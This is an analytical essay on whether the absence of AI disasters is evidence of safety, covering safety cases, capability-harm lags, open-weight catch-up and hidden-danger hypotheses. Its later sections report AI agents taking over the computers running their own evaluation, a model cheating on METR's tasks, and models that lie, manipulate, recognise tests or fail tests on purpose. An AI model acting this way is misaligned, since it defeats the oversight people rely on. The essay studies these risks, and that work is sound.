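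AI systems' failures count as evidence against danger only if danger comes from competence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long disputed that it does. Although he is one of the best-known sceptics about large language models, he argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023 that "Mediocre AI" was the near-term danger, because companies were giving unreliable systems to huge numbers of people and connecting them to other software. He wrote that power matters most and often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

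His view has changed little as the systems have improved. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), he rejects the prediction in the title and denies that present machines are superintelligent or trying to take over. Yet a month later, after another incident with Anthropic's agents, he called for companies to withdraw agents with open internet access, comparing them to cars with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). That same month he warned that AI would lead to deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

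If Marcus is right, the 59 percent guessing rate is worrying in a model that controls something important, even though it is reassuring in one that advises a would-be poisoner. A sceptic can answer that unreliable systems tend to fail early and visibly, so people learn not to trust them with much. But companies have kept giving agents more access.

The absence of an agreed major disaster is more direct evidence about Marcus's fear than about fears of superintelligence, because mediocre AI with wide access has existed since about the time he wrote. More than three and a half years without such a disaster should lower the probability that these systems often cause one. It is hard to say by how much, because Marcus gave no probability in 2023 and said that nobody knew how likely these outcomes were.

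### The inability argument

Engineers have a stricter way of arguing from what a system cannot do. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to advanced AI. Their simplest type is the inability argument, which claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. To make it, a developer has to establish six things:

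1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, has worked out how the system or its users could cause the catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed test tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the tasks even after extra training on examples of people doing them.
4. This extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
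5. The system will stay unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding plans as real attackers, or the system itself, would be.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model could not shut down a power grid. The red team might ask the model to break into a practice network with weaker defences than a real grid has. If the model fails even after training on recordings of skilled hackers, the developer can try easier and easier versions of the task to see how far the model is from success. Clymer and colleagues call this distance the margin of safety. A large margin matters because the red team will miss some plans and somebody may later find better prompts or software for the model.

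*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case whose conclusion covers one system, one kind of harm and a limited period. The developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. A new model needs its own safety case from the start.

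The popular argument from limitations skips most of these steps. Epoch did not design its test to stand in for an attack, so failing it is weak evidence about a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. The biology trial comes closer, because its tasks resemble real steps in making a virus. But Hong and colleagues did not give the models extra training for the tasks, and their volunteers were not trying to match a determined attacker. On the other hand, a real attempt would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make it harder than the trial.

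The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability succeeds when the model falls far short of that ability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone does with it. The argument can also succeed for a recent frontier model if the ability in question is demanding enough. In June 2026, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible, and Epoch's test later supported this conclusion.

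Even so, METR could not reliably measure the model's abilities because the model cheated so often. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR could judge that the model fell short, but with measurements this uncertain, it could not say precisely by how much.

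For biological weapons, developers could no longer rely in 2025 on the argument that their models were incapable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop such weapons, so they added protections. The trial that summer found little benefit to novices, but this does not show that the companies were wrong, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. A developer who claims that a model is incapable has to rule out effects of that size. The companies now rely more on what Clymer and colleagues call control arguments, which hold that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the protections around it.

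Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail more often as AI improves, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. A sceptic could ask developers to publish the margin of safety for each new model. If the margins stayed wide from one generation to the next, present limitations would be evidence about the next few years, but steadily shrinking margins would be a warning even while every model still passed.

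It is harder to argue that an open-weight model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer who keeps control of a model can withdraw it when new techniques use up its safety margin. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the argument has to allow for every improvement that anyone may make to it later.

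## The delay between capability and harm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eight months later, no known disaster has depended on this ability. But for most of that time only selected organisations could use it freely, and they were using it to repair their own software, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the ability was less dangerous than it sounded.

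The capability-harm lag is the time between an AI system first being able to cause a kind of harm and that kind of harm occurring. It starts in the laboratory, before the developer has decided whether to release the model, and continues while open-weight models catch up and malicious users learn to use the models they can get and build a working operation. After the harm occurs, someone still has to notice it and trace it to AI. The longer all this takes, the less we can infer about the newest systems from the absence of major disasters so far.

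### From the laboratory to the public

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it kept the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix flaws first. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

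Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

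The public got more limited access than the partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would reliably defeat these protections, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test. Only approved users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A public product therefore had the hacking ability from June, but an attacker seeking it had to defeat the classifiers or wait for another model.

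### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models may not take long to match today's best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three.

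The gap in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* followed in October. The two studies used different tests, so Epoch's larger figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

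If the October estimate applies to Mythos Preview, the first open-weight models to match its hacking ability were expected in October or November 2026. By early December, the record of what happens when anyone can use such models would cover at most about two months.

Someone who downloads a model also does not have to get past the developer's classifiers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

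Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from such results that it no longer matters much whether one company withholds its model. This goes too far, because a six-month delay helps if people use it, and Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws in under two months.

### From access to harm

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of open-weight release that separates the delay in obtaining an AI model from the delay in becoming able to use it. It also distinguishes three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available; and defenders.

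If a developer withholds a model, a sophisticated attacker may steal it, train a copy on its answers or wait for a rival's release. Commey gives each route a rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. When several independent routes are open, the rates add up:

average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + ...)

Suppose theft would take four years on average, copying would take two years, and a comparable open-weight model would take six months to appear. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 2 per year, which add up to 2.75, so the average wait for whichever comes first is about four and a half months. Preventing theft completely would lengthen that wait by less than two weeks.

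Opportunistic attackers have few of these routes, so withholding a model delays them much more. It may also delay defenders. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders about 17. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands because they looked dangerous, so the company finished the investigation with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

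Commey allows for a further delay between the release of a model's weights and when people can use it effectively. Some models need expensive hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Others are cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices exclude the attacker's own labour and the work of getting into a real target.

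Learning to use AI also takes time, even when access is easy. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Criminals have stronger reasons to learn than most people, but motivation alone may not be enough, as the novices in the 2025 biology trial found.

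A biological attack probably takes much longer to prepare than a digital one. A hacker has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection, and AI can help with each step. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Someone making a pathogen still has slow laboratory work to do. A few years without a disaster are therefore better evidence about AI-assisted hacking than about AI-assisted biological weapons.

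The last delay is the time it takes to notice an attack. In 2020, the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach spent about nine months in American government networks before anyone discovered them. An attacker may likewise be preparing a disaster while the record still looks clean.

### When a delay helps defenders

Commey also works out when a head start for defenders succeeds. They must put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at rate μ, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

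μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's main values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average. A six-month head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and a one-year head start about 70 percent. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. A longer head start would hardly help, because attackers would usually have their substitute before defenders were ready.

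Commey chose these values for illustration. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, or how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The ranking of release policies changes with the assumptions. With the main values, a head start followed by open release does slightly better than immediate open release with safeguards, and both do better than permanent restriction. But if misuse by opportunistic attackers is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes, permanent restriction does best.

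### What today's record tests

Suppose that every harmful ability takes exactly one year to cause a disaster, and that AI's ability doubles every six months. Ability then doubles twice during the lag, so the disasters that could have happened by today would have come from systems a quarter as able as today's best. In general:

ability tested ÷ ability today = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If harm lags capability by three months, the record so far would reflect systems about 71 percent as capable as today's, but with a two-year lag it would reflect systems only one-sixteenth as capable.

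Six months is a reasonable estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A model can also become more capable after its release. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

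A system's danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. If a serious attack takes a skilled person eight hours, an older system that can manage two hours of such work may be almost harmless by itself, and its clean record would be weak evidence about the safety of a newer one that can manage eight. If the attack takes one hour, both systems can do it, and the older one's record is much more relevant.

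Lags also vary. Some attackers will be much faster than average, so even a young system's record provides some evidence. Suppose a system has become dangerous and will eventually cause a disaster, with a constant hazard rate and an average lag of one year. The table shows how likely the disaster is to have happened by now. The likelihood ratios still use Maria's 2 percent chance that a disaster would be wrongly blamed on AI if no dangerous system existed.

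| Time since the system became dangerous | Chance of a disaster by now | Likelihood ratio of the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 0.79 |
| 6 months | 39% | 0.62 |
| 1 year | 63% | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 86% | 0.14 |

The absence of disasters is therefore good evidence that AI did not become dangerous in this sense two years ago, but weak evidence that it did not become dangerous this autumn. If Mythos Preview was dangerous in April, the chance of a disaster by December would have been about 49 percent. If restrictions raised the average lag to two years, the chance would have been 28 percent.

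### Slow adoption as protection

Narayanan and Kapoor see the delay as a real source of safety. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and their spread through society. They argue that each step has its own speed limit, and that the limits are strictest where mistakes would do the most harm.

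"Against Predictive Optimization" examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

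Even a safe and useful technology can take decades to change an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity, citing a study by the economist Paul David. Its productivity gains were hard to find for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Generative AI may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using it, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

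Experts expect a similar delay for more advanced AI. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Delays like these would explain the lack of growth and job losses from AI that puzzled Hanania, even if AI's abilities kept rising quickly.

The argument for safety follows from the same account. AI does harm when people use it, so a system cannot cause a disaster by doing a critical task badly if no hospital or power company trusts it with that task. Slow adoption lets people see small failures before they depend on the system, and it gives governments time to respond. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even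 if AI began to improve itself, because better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system.

Unlike arguments that rely on AI's present weaknesses, their argument predicts slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so a new model's success at a difficult task does not refute it. But it works better for accidents than for attacks. Electricity was killing people in the 1880s, decades before it made factories much more productive, because a live wire can kill someone without any reorganisation of work.

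Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), their reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

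That is some reason for optimism, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the change to be painless. Schools, hospitals and power grids are often poorly defended. They think that keeping dangerous abilities from attackers would gain a few months at most, and that governments should spend that time strengthening defences. They therefore do not claim that slow adoption will protect us from misuse for decades.

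### The fastest users

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, also disputes the argument about adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contends that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. And in 2025, Elon Musk's social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler".

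Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter that people can have access to a tool without depending on it. Many doctors who say they use AI mean that it transcribes their notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 percent used a chatbot as a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Even that use can make medicine safer, since an unreliable system may still catch a doctor's mistake.

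They have the stronger argument about doctors, but a single reckless user is enough to cause a disaster if that user controls something important. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI laboratories, governments and the armed forces. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Laboratories matter most to the project's forecast because they can use a new model for research immediately, without waiting for products, customers or, in most cases, regulators. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a basic disagreement between the two views about whether the decisive progress will happen inside a laboratory or depend on experience in the outside world.

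If a misaligned system did harm inside the company that built it, most stages of the lag would disappear. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, "adaptation lag", in which abilities improve faster than safety measures and government oversight can follow. Governments can better protect the public if a laboratory tells them about a dangerous ability well before malicious people get it. But when the paper appeared, the American and British testing institutes examined models only before public release, so they could miss an ability that a company was already using internally. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. If so, a catch-up time of six or seven months is far too short for anyone who waits until the ability exists to start preparing.

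Later AI systems may not be adopted as slowly as earlier ones. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep resembling past technologies.

The length of the delay also creates a difficulty for sceptics who cite both slow adoption and the clean record. If harmful uses take many years to develop, society has time to prepare, but the lack of disasters is weak evidence about present systems. If they take only weeks, the clean record is much better evidence that present systems are safe, but society will have little time to react when a dangerous one appears. A sceptic could avoid this difficulty by arguing that accidents come slowly and attacks quickly, so that the clean record is reassuring about attacks and slow adoption is reassuring about accidents. This is reasonable, but the newest models would still be almost untested.

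The early weeks of Covid-19 show how misleading a delayed record of harm can be when the danger is growing. The AI Futures Project cites Tyler Cowen's March 2020 distinction between "growthers", who extended the rising curve of infections, and "base-raters", who reasoned that the world seldom changes quickly. If infections double every four days and deaths follow infections by 20 days, today's deaths reflect an epidemic one thirty-second as large as the present one. The comparison shows how a lag works, but it does not show that AI risk is growing like a virus. Nobody has a count of attempts to cause a disaster with AI comparable to the infection counts that doctors could make before the deaths came.

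### Harm that precautions prevent

A long delay may give people time to prevent a disaster. If they succeed, the original warning looks foolish, because the absence of harm looks the same whether precautions worked or were never needed. This is called the preparedness paradox.

The best-known example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed without a catastrophe. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, while others concluded that the danger had been invented.

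Like the absence of sabotage in 1942, the quiet new year was only slight evidence against the danger. Suppose the repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A quiet new year was then 90 percent likely if the danger was real and practically certain if it was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

Better evidence comes from places where precautions were missing or incomplete. Italy and Russia prepared much less for Y2K than the United States or Britain, yet they also had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for all their customers. Some uncorrected programs did fail, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated mothers' ages and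 gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers could also set a test computer's clock forward and see what happened. This evidence suggests that the fault was real and could do serious harm, but that a general collapse was unlikely even with much less preparation.

The same problem arose with PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily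 limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, nobody had reported mass exploitation.

In this case, a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers were a small unprotected group. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had broken into them by 26 October, so at least some attackers had learned to use the flaws within days. The break-ins do not show how many ordinary websites would have been compromised without the fixes, because decoys are easier to attack than most real sites.

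Investigators could compare real websites that installed the fixes late with similar ones that installed them immediately. Many break-ins among the late ones would suggest that the fixes prevented a much larger attack. If most of the late ones avoided break-ins too, the likelier explanation would be that few attackers had tried, or that the flaws were hard to use on ordinary sites. For the flaws that Mythos Preview found, researchers could similarly check how many an attacker with an ordinary open-weight model could have found and exploited before they were repaired.

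## Dangers that may not show in advance

A delay between ability and harm weakens the evidence from a clean record only for a while. But under some hypotheses about AI, the record would stay clean until the disaster, however long that takes. A disaster may require several abilities that no system yet has together. A system with bad aims may behave well while it is weak or watched. A flaw may have no effect until unusual conditions trigger it.

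### Thresholds

If a plan has twenty steps and one failure ruins it, a system that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time will complete the plan less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per step, it will succeed 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Someone who counted only completed plans would see almost no successes at first and then many, even though the system's skill at each step had improved steadily.

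The missing part may also be a motive. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took over the computers that were running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the agents did nearly everything that an attempt to seize power would involve. The main differences, in his view, were that they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

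A sceptic can reply that these parts matter most, because a model that is able to cause harm but has no wish to is not a threat. Still, if Christiano is right, a lack of ability explains less of the absence of disasters than it seems to. Nobody can be sure that the next model will have the same aims as this one.

If the threshold is still ahead, a clean record is just as likely as if there were no danger, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A small chance that some system has already crossed the threshold makes little difference. If that chance is 5 percent, and such a system would have caused an agreed disaster by now with 80 percent probability, the ratio falls to 0.96, using the same 2 percent chance of a false alarm as before.

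But the hypothesis does predict that some of the abilities needed for an attack will appear before the full set, and testers can look for them. Suppose a certain kind of attack needs five abilities. If AI capable of it is less than five years away, the chance that tests would already have found at least three of them might be 90 percent, compared with 40 percent if it is further off. Finding fewer than three would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.17, which is strong evidence against near-term danger of this kind. Finding three or more would favour near-term danger by 2.25 to one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sceptic who wants to refute a threshold hypothesis should look at how many of the abilities have appeared rather than at the number of disasters.

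### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that developers can't establish that an AI is safe by keeping it in a closed environment and watching whether it cooperates. An intelligent system with aims opposed to theirs would cooperate too, in order to be released. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it becomes more intelligent, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

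Bostrom also described how the preceding years might look. Driverless vehicles have some accidents, which engineers trace to poor judgement, and more intelligent vehicles have fewer. People conclude that smarter systems are safer, and those who keep predicting disaster lose credibility. The conclusion is true of every system people have observed by then, but not of one intelligent enough to anticipate what its developers will do and plan for it.

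The turn does not require pretence. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal better. Its behaviour changes because it has a new ability, while its goal stays the same.

Perfectly good behaviour is equally likely from a system that shares our aims and from one that hides different aims perfectly. But to hide its aims, a system has to work out that hiding them would help and then do it well, and the first systems to try will probably do it badly. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly that before an AI can take over the world, it must pass through stages in which it has much the same desires but lacks the ability. If the treacherous turn hypothesis is right, we should therefore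 expect a period of clumsy deception. If nobody had ever caught a model deceiving anyone, that would be a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

According to Christiano, present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. We would expect this if training can produce systems with unintended aims and some skill at concealing them. It is much weaker evidence that any system has a long-term plan, since a model that cheats to pass a test may have no aim beyond passing it.

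It also makes future good behaviour harder to interpret. If developers report much less cheating in 2027, they may have fixed the problem, or the models may have become better at hiding it. One way to tell would be to check whether cheating had fallen as much in situations the models did not recognise as tests.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Such situations are becoming harder to create. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before a model's release. A good result is weaker evidence of safety when the model recognises the test, though recognising it is not a sign of bad aims.

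Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 80 percent of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of those it recognises as tests. An aligned model accidentally misbehaves in 2 percent of tests. The table gives the likelihood ratio of each result for misalignment against alignment.

| Share of tests the model recognises | If it passes a test | If it fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 40 |
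| Half | 0.61 | 20 |
| Nine in ten | 0.94 | 4 |

As a model detects more of the tests it is given, passes lose their value as evidence before failures do. If it detects nine tests in ten, a pass is almost no evidence of alignment, but a failure is still fairly good evidence of misalignment.

The value of running more tests depends on whether the same misaligned models recognise every test. If a misaligned model has an even chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it will pass ten in a row only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for an aligned model, so ten passes would be very reassuring. But if half of all misaligned models recognise every test and the other half recognise none, a misaligned model has a 50 percent chance of passing all ten, and an eleventh test of the same sort would provide almost no further evidence.

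The inability argument has the same problem, because a model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability might do badly on purpose. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues require that the model still fail after extra training on the task.

In one respect, the clean record is better evidence than a test, since a model in ordinary use has less reason to think that the situation is artificial. But a model that is waiting to act until it is strong enough would wait in ordinary use too. Someone would have to notice other signs, and in the interview excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

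### Rare triggers

A flaw can stay hidden even when no one and nothing is hiding it. One flaw went undetected through five million automated tests before Mythos Preview found it. The clean record is stronger evidence against flaws with common triggers than against flaws with rare ones. If one conversation in a billion happened to contain words that led an AI system to cause a disaster, the 400 billion conversations assumed earlier would have led to about 400 disasters, so the clean record rules out a trigger that common. It does not rule out a trigger that occurs once in ten trillion conversations, because there was a 96 percent chance that such a trigger would not have occurred yet.

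Other triggers do not depend on the number of conversations. They might include a war between major powers, or a continent-wide internet failure while hospitals and power companies rely on AI agents. If such an event happens on average once in 20 years, the chance of none in the past four was 82 percent. The likelihood ratio of the clean record is then 0.82, even if the event would have been certain to cause a disaster. If the conditions cannot arise until companies use far more agents than they do now, the ratio is 1.

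This kind of danger is easier to test for than a treacherous turn, because an ordinary fault does not depend on whether the system detects signs of being watched. Just as engineers tested for Y2K by setting clocks forward, developers could cut off an agent's usual sources of information, or let thousands of agents trade with one another in a simulated market. But developers first have to think of the right conditions to test.

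### A fear that nothing could refute

The obvious objection to all three hypotheses is that any fear could be defended this way. Suppose someone claims that power grids around the world will collapse once there are 500 million electric cars. The grids have coped so far, as they would if the claim were true. Someone else says the collapse will come at a billion cars, and a third person says it will come if we stop adding electric cars. Today's evidence fits these claims equally well, so if that fit were a reason to believe one, it would be a reason to believe the others. But they can't all guide policy, because the first two call for fewer electric cars and the third for more.

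One person may want to stop building AI models for fear that the next one will turn on us, while another may want to continue for fear that without it we will be helpless against the next pandemic. If neither danger would show in advance, neither person can cite the absence of disasters so far as support.

The objection is right that the absence of disasters so far leaves the probability of such a hypothesis unchanged. The argument then has to be about the reasons for assigning that probability in the first place. There is no reason to believe the claim about electric cars, so it starts out very improbable and stays that way.

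The AI hypotheses all have some independent support, but in varying amounts. The threshold hypothesis has the most, because the arithmetic of long plans is simple and testers can measure many of the separate abilities. Ordinary software has a long history of failures with rare triggers. Evidence that models can deceive people and recognise tests gives some support to the treacherous turn, but there is much less evidence that any model has a lasting aim it would have reason to hide.

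As with Warren's saboteurs, the absence of disasters makes hidden danger from AI more likely but danger overall less likely. People who conclude that the danger must be hidden therefore also have reason to be less sure that it exists.

### Missing proof and failed searches

This disagreement came up in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it, found Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident, and put the chance of extinction from misalignment at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms wrote that criticising an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive points to "a problem with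 your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves".

Critics in the discussion that followed found this baffling, since too little evidence for an idea sounds like a problem with the idea. A defender of the remark asked them to imagine a claim, made before the telescope, that other planets had moons. Nobody should have expected proof then, so the lack of it was no reason to think the claim false. A person could still reject the claim as improbable to begin with. A null result is different, because a search has failed to find something the hypothesis predicted. Anyone who predicted that every AI as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic has had a null result.

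One critic answered that many other claims about the planets were just as plausible at the time and turned out to be wrong, so anyone who believed in the moons would merely have been lucky. A better argument was that if the leading advocates of an idea write a whole book and a careful reader finds nothing convincing in it, that counts as a failed search for evidence.

The defender's distinction is correct, and it is the same as the one between looking for bear tracks in snow and on bare rock. But the critic is right that reading a book is a kind of search. Suppose a short popular book would convince a careful reader half the time if its thesis were true and a quarter of the time if it were false. If the book fails to convince the reader, the likelihood ratio is about 0.67, which is modest evidence against the thesis. The evidence would be weaker if good arguments on the subject were too technical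 for such a book.

MIRI's pessimism also rests partly on a failed search. Harms attributes it to many years of looking hard for ways to align a superintelligence without finding any. It is reasonable to treat that failure as evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the searchers were to find a solution if one existed. A small group working before the relevant systems had been built might easily have missed it.

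Elsewhere in the post, Harms goes too far, or nearly so. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that most models look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm. Harms also thinks tests already reveal plenty of bad behaviour, but would not believe that language models were aligned even if everything seemed fine. These positions are consistent, since a person who is 95 percent sure that an AI is misaligned should still be about 90 percent sure after seeing good behaviour that is half as likely from a misaligned AI as from an aligned one. But anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment has to become at least slightly less sure of it when they see good behaviour.

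### Forecasts with dates

People who believe in a danger that has not yet appeared can still say what they expect to see and by when. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did so in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, published on 10 November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could replace them with the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

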